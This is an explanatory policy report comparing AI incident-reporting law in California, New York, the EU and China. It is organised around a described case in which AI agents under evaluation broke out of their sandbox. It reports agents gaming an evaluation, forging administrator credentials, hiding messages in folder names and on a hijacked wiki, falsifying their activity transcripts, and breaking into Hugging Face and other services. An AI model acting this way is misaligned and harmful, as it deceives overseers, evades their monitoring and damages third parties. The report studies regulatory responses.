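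The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' servers. This was reward hacking, as in case 1, but it had serious effects outside OpenAI. It didn't improve the agents' scores, because many already had the answer they needed and wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

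Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied credentials, private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used passwords or keys exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Neither company's first disclosure reports a physical injury or gives a figure for the losses.

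Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It told law enforcement and published its disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The safety filters on commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack logs, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It connected them to the break-in and told Hugging Face on 20 July. It made the matter public on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August.

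A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office. There is no public record of a report to California under SB 53.

### What California requires

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, under section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code (reproduced by Counsel Stack). This enacted deadline differs from the one in a California State Assembly committee analysis, which runs 15 days from the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as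 the police, within 24 hours.

The report form asks for only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The last item shows that the duty does not depend on whether the public can use the model. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, by contrast, exclude research on services that a company has not yet offered to the public.

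A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. The Chinese incident rules, by contrast, require a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Members of the public can also report to Cal OES, so Hugging Face could have done so once it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

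The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, so outsiders may learn how many incidents it reviewed but not which companies were involved.

According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General. It sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties.

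### Why the break-in did not clearly qualify

Section 22757.11(d) defines the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What must happen | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because there was no known injury |
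| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No, because there was no known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because there was no known injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

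LawAI says the first three kinds of incident require physical harm that has already occurred. This is nearly right, but a property loss of more than $1 billion could count as catastrophic harm even if nobody was injured. The clause on loss of control matters most for training. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, which were attacking another company without its knowledge, but the clause applies only if somebody is hurt.

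The remaining category is deception, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that the agents used it to get around OpenAI's controls and monitoring. They forged administrator credentials and hid messages in folder names, and LawAI adds that some falsified the transcripts of their own activity.

The clause on deception excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could exploit software, not to elicit attempts to deceive OpenAI, so KQED goes too far in concluding that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The exclusion also would not cover the earlier conduct in reinforcement learning runs, because those were training.

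OpenAI's better argument is that the incident did not increase catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and nothing they did came close to killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. They were also running without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its released products. In a later test, the company found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of its models, which an official could cite as evidence that catastrophic risk had increased, at least for the research model.

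LawAI thinks a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence. China's research ethics rules pose a similar problem, because a project leader must decide whether an agent's misconduct is a "change in ethical risk". In both cases, the company first decides for itself whether it must report. OpenAI had a defensible case for not reporting to California, but the state's law does not clearly exclude the incident.

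If the clause on deception did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident.

| What might count as discovery | Report due |
|---|---|
| An internal team sees the messages and forbidden internet access, around 26 May | Around 10 June |
| Responders trace the network scanning to the evaluation, 27 June | 12 July |
| Investigators find that agents control the package service, 5 July | 20 July |
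| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August |

Only a report made by the earliest deadline would have reached officials before the break-in. At that point, the agents had mainly exchanged notes and reached the internet, so OpenAI could more easily have argued that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. If the law required a report only after serious harm, OpenAI would not have had to report until after the agents attacked Hugging Face.

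### The threshold of 10^26 operations

SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

OpenAI describes IM1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say how many operations its training used. LawAI could not determine from public data whether IM1 was above the threshold. If it was below, reporting its conduct would have been voluntary, because SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

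LawAI expects more efficient algorithms to soon produce models that are more capable than today's best but stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer would not have to report a critical safety incident that involved only such a model, however dangerous the model was.

The threshold also creates uncertainty during training, because a model may misbehave before its training passes 10^26 operations. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training a model and intends to use that much computing power, which suggests that the law can cover an unfinished model. But a developer could argue that a model is not a frontier model until it passes the threshold.

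### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires reports that do not depend on an incident. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The state could therefore learn about a dangerous model that the public will never use.

The word "any" weakens this requirement. As LawAI points out, the developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. OpenAI might have mentioned IM1's behaviour in a later summary if it had assessed the model's catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not require a summary to list incidents. Even a candid summary could arrive months after agents first got past the company's controls.

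### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would limit such incidents to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

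This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not clearly cover the message board or an agent that took over only its developer's own network. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, arguing that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking while taking credit for slowing them down.

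Governor Gavin Newsom responded with Executive Order N-9-26, which directs California's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend changes to the law. According to LawAI, the recommendations must include an updated definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control like the one at OpenAI. The order itself does not change what developers must report. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported on 18 September that the order also revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

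LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* goes much further than OpenAI's proposal. It would make several events reportable as soon as they occur, even if they cause no harm. These events include a model circumventing its developer's controls, a model carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, and the theft of unreleased model weights. LawAI prefers triggers like these because people can observe them, whereas deciding whether catastrophic risk has increased requires judgement.

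LawAI would also make these changes:

- Frontier developers would have to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training, whatever the number of training operations.
- They would have to report near misses and other events that they consider materially important to public safety, public health or national security.
- They would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and keep the evidence for five years.
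- Cal OES could add new kinds of incident by regulation, demand records and testimony, and examine the systems involved.
- Quarterly reports on catastrophic risk would replace the summaries of internal use, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level last reported.

A company that must report only the incidents it discovers has less reason to look for them. The proposed duty to detect incidents would address this problem. For example, OpenAI says it had monitored many of its frontier training runs by examining the models' written reasoning, but had not monitored the evaluations from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

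LawAI's catch-all still leaves the developer to judge which events are important. LawAI argues that this creates little legal uncertainty, because the duty depends on what the company itself believes. But the state would struggle to prove that a company that stayed silent had considered an event important.

The Governor of California published the agency's recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for wider incident reporting and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors.

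The recommendations were still proposals at the start of December. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them. Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for laws that had not yet passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, but the new Legislature would not meet until 7 December.

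### New York and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Large frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

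The shorter deadline would not have settled the Hugging Face case, because the amended Act defines a critical safety incident much as California does. The version that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered autonomous action by a model without a user's request, and critical failures of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers would still have had to judge the risk, but an incident could have qualified without the model deceiving anyone. The Next Web reports that Illinois has also passed a law with stronger requirements than SB 53.

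No federal statute specifically requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour in training, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. General cybersecurity rules may require reports of some break-ins, but mainly from the company that was attacked. For example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents affecting them within 72 hours. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose their own material cybersecurity incidents, which would not normally include damage that their agents did only to somebody else.

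The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers but does not require anyone to report it. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, LawAI finds a plausible argument for applying the Act to break-ins by AI agents. Courts would first have to decide whether a company can have the intent the Act requires when its agents act on their own initiative.

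If the federal government adopts reporting rules at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate them, and a developer could then comply with the federal rules instead.

### The four cases

The table compares SB 53 with the two main proposals for changing it, assuming a frontier developer subject to California law trained the agent.

| Case | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | LawAI's proposal |
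|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheating in training, no outside effect | Only if the model's deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | If the model circumvents its developer's controls, or the developer considers the event important enough |
| 2. The ROME incident | No, because the model was too small | Probably not | Yes |
| 3. A break-in by an agent in training | Arguable for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face | Yes, if it could compromise confidential information | Yes |
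| 4. The same conduct after release | As in case 2 or 3 | Outside the proposed extension to training and evaluation | Yes |

In case 1, SB 53 could cover behaviour that most of the Chinese rules miss. If a model systematically deceived its developer about a dangerous ability, that might demonstrate greater catastrophic risk even if the model affected nothing outside the company. Merely finding a trick for passing its coding tests would not demonstrate that risk.

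ROME is too small to fall under SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or small unit of text. With about 3 billion active parameters, ROME would have needed more than 5 quadrillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than any plausible training run for such a model would use. Even without the threshold, the incident would not clearly qualify for reporting, because ROME's mining injured nobody and the researchers' account does not establish that it tried to deceive them.

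Case 4 shows that California and China treat public release differently. Under China's generative AI measures, releasing a model as a public service can give its developer a reporting duty it did not have before. SB 53 applies the same four definitions before and after release, so a developer would still not have to report an agent that broke into another company without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer, even if millions of people were using it.

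## European Union: serious incidents and models not yet on the market

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission interprets this duty as covering a serious cyberattack even if nobody is hurt, while California's SB 53 generally doesn't require a report in that case. But SB 53 expressly covers internal use, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to a model still in training.

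### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In EU law, a provider is whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market.

The duty applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models.

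The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can come before training ends, so the AI Office may know about a model well before its launch. But the notice gives the size of the training run and does not have to mention accidents.

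Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. These fines can now reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A definition written for AI systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

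- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act treats a model, essentially a set of weights, as one component of a system, which people can use for some purpose. LawAI traces the poor fit to how legislators wrote the Act. They first designed it for systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applications, and added a section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That section uses the term "serious incident" but has no definition of its own.

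The provider of a system with a specific purpose can usually foresee whom a malfunction would hurt, and the four harms cover most of what could go wrong. A general-purpose agent can do serious damage that is not among them. LawAI considers "serious harm to property" the only one of the four that could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face break-in, but "property" here appears to mean physical objects, in which case OpenAI had nothing to report.

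The infrastructure clause is also narrow, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. If an agent shut down a power grid for a day before engineers restored it, the provider could argue that the clause did not apply. Under the CAC's incident rules, a ten-minute outage can be enough.

### Cybersecurity breaches and the Code's deadlines

The Commission has tried to fill this gap through interpretation. Paragraph 103 of its guidelines extends the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters. Self-exfiltration means a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. The Commission reasons that such breaches may affect the provider's other duties under Article 55, which are to reduce systemic risks and to protect the model and its infrastructure.

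The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also includes these breaches. For companies that sign the code, Measure 9.3 replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
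| A serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. ROME's team first suspected a configuration fault or an intruder, so a team in its position would have no deadline until it began to suspect its own agent.

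The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider must update the report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. These rules require far more detail than California's "short and plain statement".

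The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says it would have expected the template to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

It is less clear whether "cyberattacks" means attacks on the model, attacks by the model or both. The guidelines refer to the duty to protect the model, which suggests attacks on it. LawAI replies that the model is the actor in self-exfiltration. The Code supports LawAI's view, because it refers to what the model's involvement "led to" and lists cyber offences by models among the risks that providers must address. Neither the guidelines nor the Code explains how bad a breach must be to count as serious or sets numerical thresholds like those in the CAC's annex.

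The Code does not require providers to report a near miss separately. When a provider reports a serious incident, it must include any data on related near misses. It must also reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. If it then updates the framework, it must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. The AI Office might learn of the near miss from that version, but only if the provider chose to describe it there.

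### How much force each text has

Only the Act binds every provider. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them risks a dispute with the authority that can fine it.

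The Code is voluntary. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow it, and may reduce their fines for commitments they have carried out. Other providers must show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and can expect more requests for information. They must still meet the duty in Article 55, but not the Code's five-day deadline.

Another weakness of the Code is that its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code's where they conflict. If the Court of Justice ruled that a serious incident must involve one of the four harms in Article 3(49), a signatory could argue that, despite the Code's clause on cybersecurity breaches, it did not have to report a breach that caused none of those harms.

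### Whether the Act covers a model in training

A literal reading of the EU AI Act suggests that a lab need not report serious incidents involving a model that is not yet on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the exclusion covers the development of commercial products. A European Commission page for the public also describes such work before release as outside the Act.

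On this reading, an agent's break-in at another company during training is part of an excluded activity, so the developer does not have to report it to the AI Office, however serious the damage.

On the purposive reading, the duty exists so that the AI Office learns about dangerous models before they cause large-scale harm, and excluding everything before launch would defeat much of that purpose. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's development. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first main stage of training, and providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. LawAI cites authors who conclude that a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch.

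But a rule about how long a duty lasts does not determine which models the duty covers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns against confusing the two. Also, if a lab cancels a launch after an accident, the model never reaches the market, and on most readings the AI Office cannot make the lab report the accident.

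The guidelines provide a stronger argument where the lab already sells an earlier version. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether it is built before or after release. Suppose a lab releases a chatbot in Europe in April, then uses reinforcement learning to turn the same pre-trained model into a coding agent, and the agent attacks an outside server in July. In the Commission's view, the agent is a version of a model that has been on the market since April, so the exclusion for earlier research no longer applies. If the lab had built the agent from a new pre-training run, the agent would be a new model and the lab could still rely on the exclusion.

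### Models used only inside a company

Internal use is a separate problem, because a company may run a finished model for months without releasing it. Pistillo points out that the Act applies to an AI *system* once its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". The corresponding clause on general-purpose *models* mentions only placing them on the market.

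Recital 97 of the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this covers most internal use at leading labs, since a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, and adding them makes it part of a system.

The same recital exempts a model that is used only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes the code for a company's commercial chatbot would have difficulty meeting the first condition. Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because "sole purpose" excludes a model that also does other work.

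| The model's situation | Literal reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| New model in training, with an EU launch planned | Outside the Act until launch | Duties run from the start of pre-training |
| More training on a model already sold in the EU | Arguably outside until the new version's release | Inside, as the same model |
| Unreleased model that staff in the EU use to build products | Outside until release | Inside, as part of a system in service |
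| Experimental model used only for scientific research | Outside | Usually outside |

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI was doing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky thinks the Act needs updating if its exemption for testing covers agents that escape.

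Another argument relies on the fact that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. An agent that has left its sandbox is certainly acting in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. A lab would answer that it had planned a closed test, and that an accidental escape does not turn it into a real-world one. The Commission could accept either argument without contradicting its guidelines.

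### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, although the model mainly responsible, IM1, was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. LawAI argues that the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, brought the incident within the Act. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The Act and the Code both cover indirect causes, so Sol did not have to be the main cause. LawAI reasons that once OpenAI had to report Sol's part, the "relevant information" about the incident had to include IM1.

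OpenAI might have objected that the Sol agents in its evaluation had weaker safeguards than the product it sold. That objection largely fails, because the Code counts versions with different safeguards as versions of one model. A better objection is that the agents had reached the internet and begun their misconduct before Sol's release. If IM1 had acted alone, LawAI's argument would have failed. The AI Office would then have had to show that IM1 was itself on the market, either through internal use or because it shared a pre-training run with a model that OpenAI sold in Europe.

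OpenAI also did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty at least partly explains OpenAI's approach to reporting. OpenAI could also have classed the RubyGems incident as a near miss if none of the packages stole anything, but the Australian breach would be harder to describe that way.

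A later case shows how little outsiders can learn about whether a company reported on time. For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission has acknowledged receiving a report but will not give its date, and nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to meet. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the Code's deadlines applied. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly.

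The Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission warns in its guidelines that from August 2026 it will enforce the rules against providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". A company that still owed a report about an incident in May might therefore face enforcement, but the Commission would first have to show that the Act required the report.

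The Commission can also request information from AI companies. By early September it had sent requests to more than 30 of them around the world, its first regulatory action under the Act. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex that the AI Office's strongest power is to fine and that it cannot keep a model off the European market. However, the guidelines list a recall among the measures the Commission can request from a provider.

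### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 contains a separate duty to report serious incidents, often confused with the one in Article 55. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some recruitment or medical care tools, and the reports go to national authorities. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes Article 55, so its examples and definitions do not settle what a developer of general-purpose models must report.

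*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. It set no new date for Article 73, which is in a later chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. But the postponed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty can have little practical effect before December 2027.

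A coding agent in training is not normally a high-risk system. If another company later built the agent into a high-risk system, that company would have to report under Article 73, and the agent's developer might separately have to report under Article 55.

### A Chinese lab that sells in Europe

A Chinese lab that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market has the same duties as a European one, and it must first appoint a representative in the EU. Uploading the weights for anyone in Europe to download counts as placing the model on the market. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not remove the duties in Article 55. Under China's Interim Measures, by contrast, a developer that only publishes weights is probably not a provider. A lab can avoid the European rules by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. Labs have until 2 August 2027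 to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

The two sets of duties overlap very little. The table covers cases where the model is already on the EU market, the agent acts on its own initiative and no catch-all clause applies.

| Event | What the lab owes Chinese authorities | What it owes the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies its own weights to an outside server | Arguably nothing below the CAC's thresholds, though this is a data security incident | A report, within five days if the lab has signed the Code |
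| The agent breaks into a European company and copies private code | Probably nothing under the CAC's incident rules, because the victim is abroad | A report, if the breach is serious |
| The agent takes 40,000 people's records from a company in Shanghai | Nothing under the CAC's incident rules; unclear under the Personal Information Protection Law | A report, if the breach is serious |
| The lab finds a vulnerability in software that it sells in China | A report to MIIT within two days | Nothing under Article 55, unless a serious incident follows |
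| A chatbot gives one user banned political content | A report under Article 14 of the Interim Measures | Nothing |

Article 55 does not require the victim to be in the EU. In the third row's case, a Chinese lab could therefore have to report a break-in at a Chinese company to EU authorities without clearly having to report it to Chinese authorities.

Such a report could conflict with Chinese law. China's rules on vulnerabilities generally prohibit giving unpublished details of a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's supplier. The Code requires the final report to explain how the incident happened, and lets providers redact information only where EU law requires it. A lab whose agent had used an unknown flaw might have to wait until the supplier fixed it before giving the AI Office a full explanation. LawAI notes that Article 78(5) allows EU regulators to share some of this information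 with their American counterparts, which would give a Chinese lab another reason for caution.

Whether the lab's duty extends to training depends on the same arguments as for an American company. But putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the Union, so a lab that runs an unreleased agent only in Hangzhou is harder to bring within the Act than one with engineers in Paris. Pistillo suggests that Article 2(1)(c) might apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, for example when staff there use an internal agent's research results. LawAI would like the duty to cover unreleased models that have a substantial effect in the EU, but doubts that the present text does.

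### The four cases

The cheating in case 1 causes none of the four harms and no cybersecurity breach, so there is no incident to report. If the cheating showed that the model had become much more inclined to deceive its developers, a signatory to the Code would have to reassess its safety framework.

ROME, the agent in case 2, was far too small to be presumed a systemic-risk model, even though the EU's threshold is lower than California's. The result might differ for a larger model that was already on sale in Europe. Paragraph 103 covers breaches of a model's own physical infrastructure, so the AI Office could treat an unauthorised connection out of the training servers as reportable even if no outsider was harmed. The provider would probably dispute that the breach was serious.

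On the Commission's interpretation, the lab must report Case 3 if the agent is a version of a model already on the EU market, or if such a model took part in the break-in. If the agent is an entirely new model, the lab has no duty to report under the literal reading, but it does under the purposive reading if it plans to release the model in Europe. The AI Office might have to wait until the launch to enforce that duty.

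In case 4, if the model is available in the EU and has systemic risk, the lab can no longer argue that it is outside the Act. The lab would then have to report a serious break-in even if the user had asked for something harmless, whereas China's Interim Measures would require a report only if the agent had also produced illegal content.

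## Voluntary commitments and what companies publish

Companies can promise to report more than the law requires, as signatories to the EU's Code of Practice did when they accepted fixed deadlines for serious incidents. Chinese companies have signed several pledges on AI safety, but none is known to include a promise to tell a government or another lab when an agent misbehaves in training. Most public knowledge of such behaviour comes from the little that companies have chosen to publish.

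### Chinese industry pledges

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are the broadest of the Chinese pledges. The alliance works closely with CAICT, the think tank under MIIT. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the commitments, including DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises the six things they agreed to do:

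- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, for example through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- strengthen data security
- improve the security of AI software and hardware
- increase transparency and enable outside oversight
- research frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

The companies also agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout development, so the commitments cover training, which the Interim Measures largely leave out. The promise of transparency comes closest to a reporting duty, but it doesn't specify what companies should report, to whom or by when. A company could keep that promise by publishing a general account of its safety work.

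CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluations. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, despite the lack of binding enforcement. The answers would give CAICT, which is close to a ministry, some view of what happens inside the labs. But CAICT didn't ask about specific incidents, so a lab could have answered every question without mentioning that an agent had attacked a server. In July 2025 CAICT and its partners released an expanded version of the commitments, which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks.

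The alliance also led commitments on agent safety, which 13 Chinese companies signed in early February 2026. AI Safety in China mentions these commitments but describes no promise to report incidents.

A third pledge followed on 4 November 2026, when 20 organisations led by CAICT launched a "Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development" at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among the founders. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Three deal with security defences, internal governance and ways to verify and trust agents. The others cover shared infrastructure, compatibility between systems, user protection, industrial use and wider access to the technology.

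The founders also agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee their development of agents. This could in principle extend to training, but the public cannot oversee training runs it doesn't know about, and the measures in ChinaTechNews' summary include no duty to tell anyone about an incident. Less than three weeks earlier, Tencent had acknowledged that its agents had behaved in unintended ways towards Alibaba's map service, but only after outside researchers had published their findings.

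### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two other Chinese companies joined later, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models before and during training, as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported, and to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe enough.

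They also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) notes two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. A lab could use either exception to keep an agent's escape secret, since an account of how it got out might help an attacker or a competitor.

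Under the Seoul text, if companies cannot publish some details, they should still share them with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". For Zhipu, that means the Chinese government. This is the closest any Chinese lab is known to have come to promising to tell the state about risks in training. But the details concern how the company is implementing the commitments, and the company decides what is appropriate. Zhipu could handle a dangerous incident under its own procedures and tell nobody without clearly breaking the commitments.

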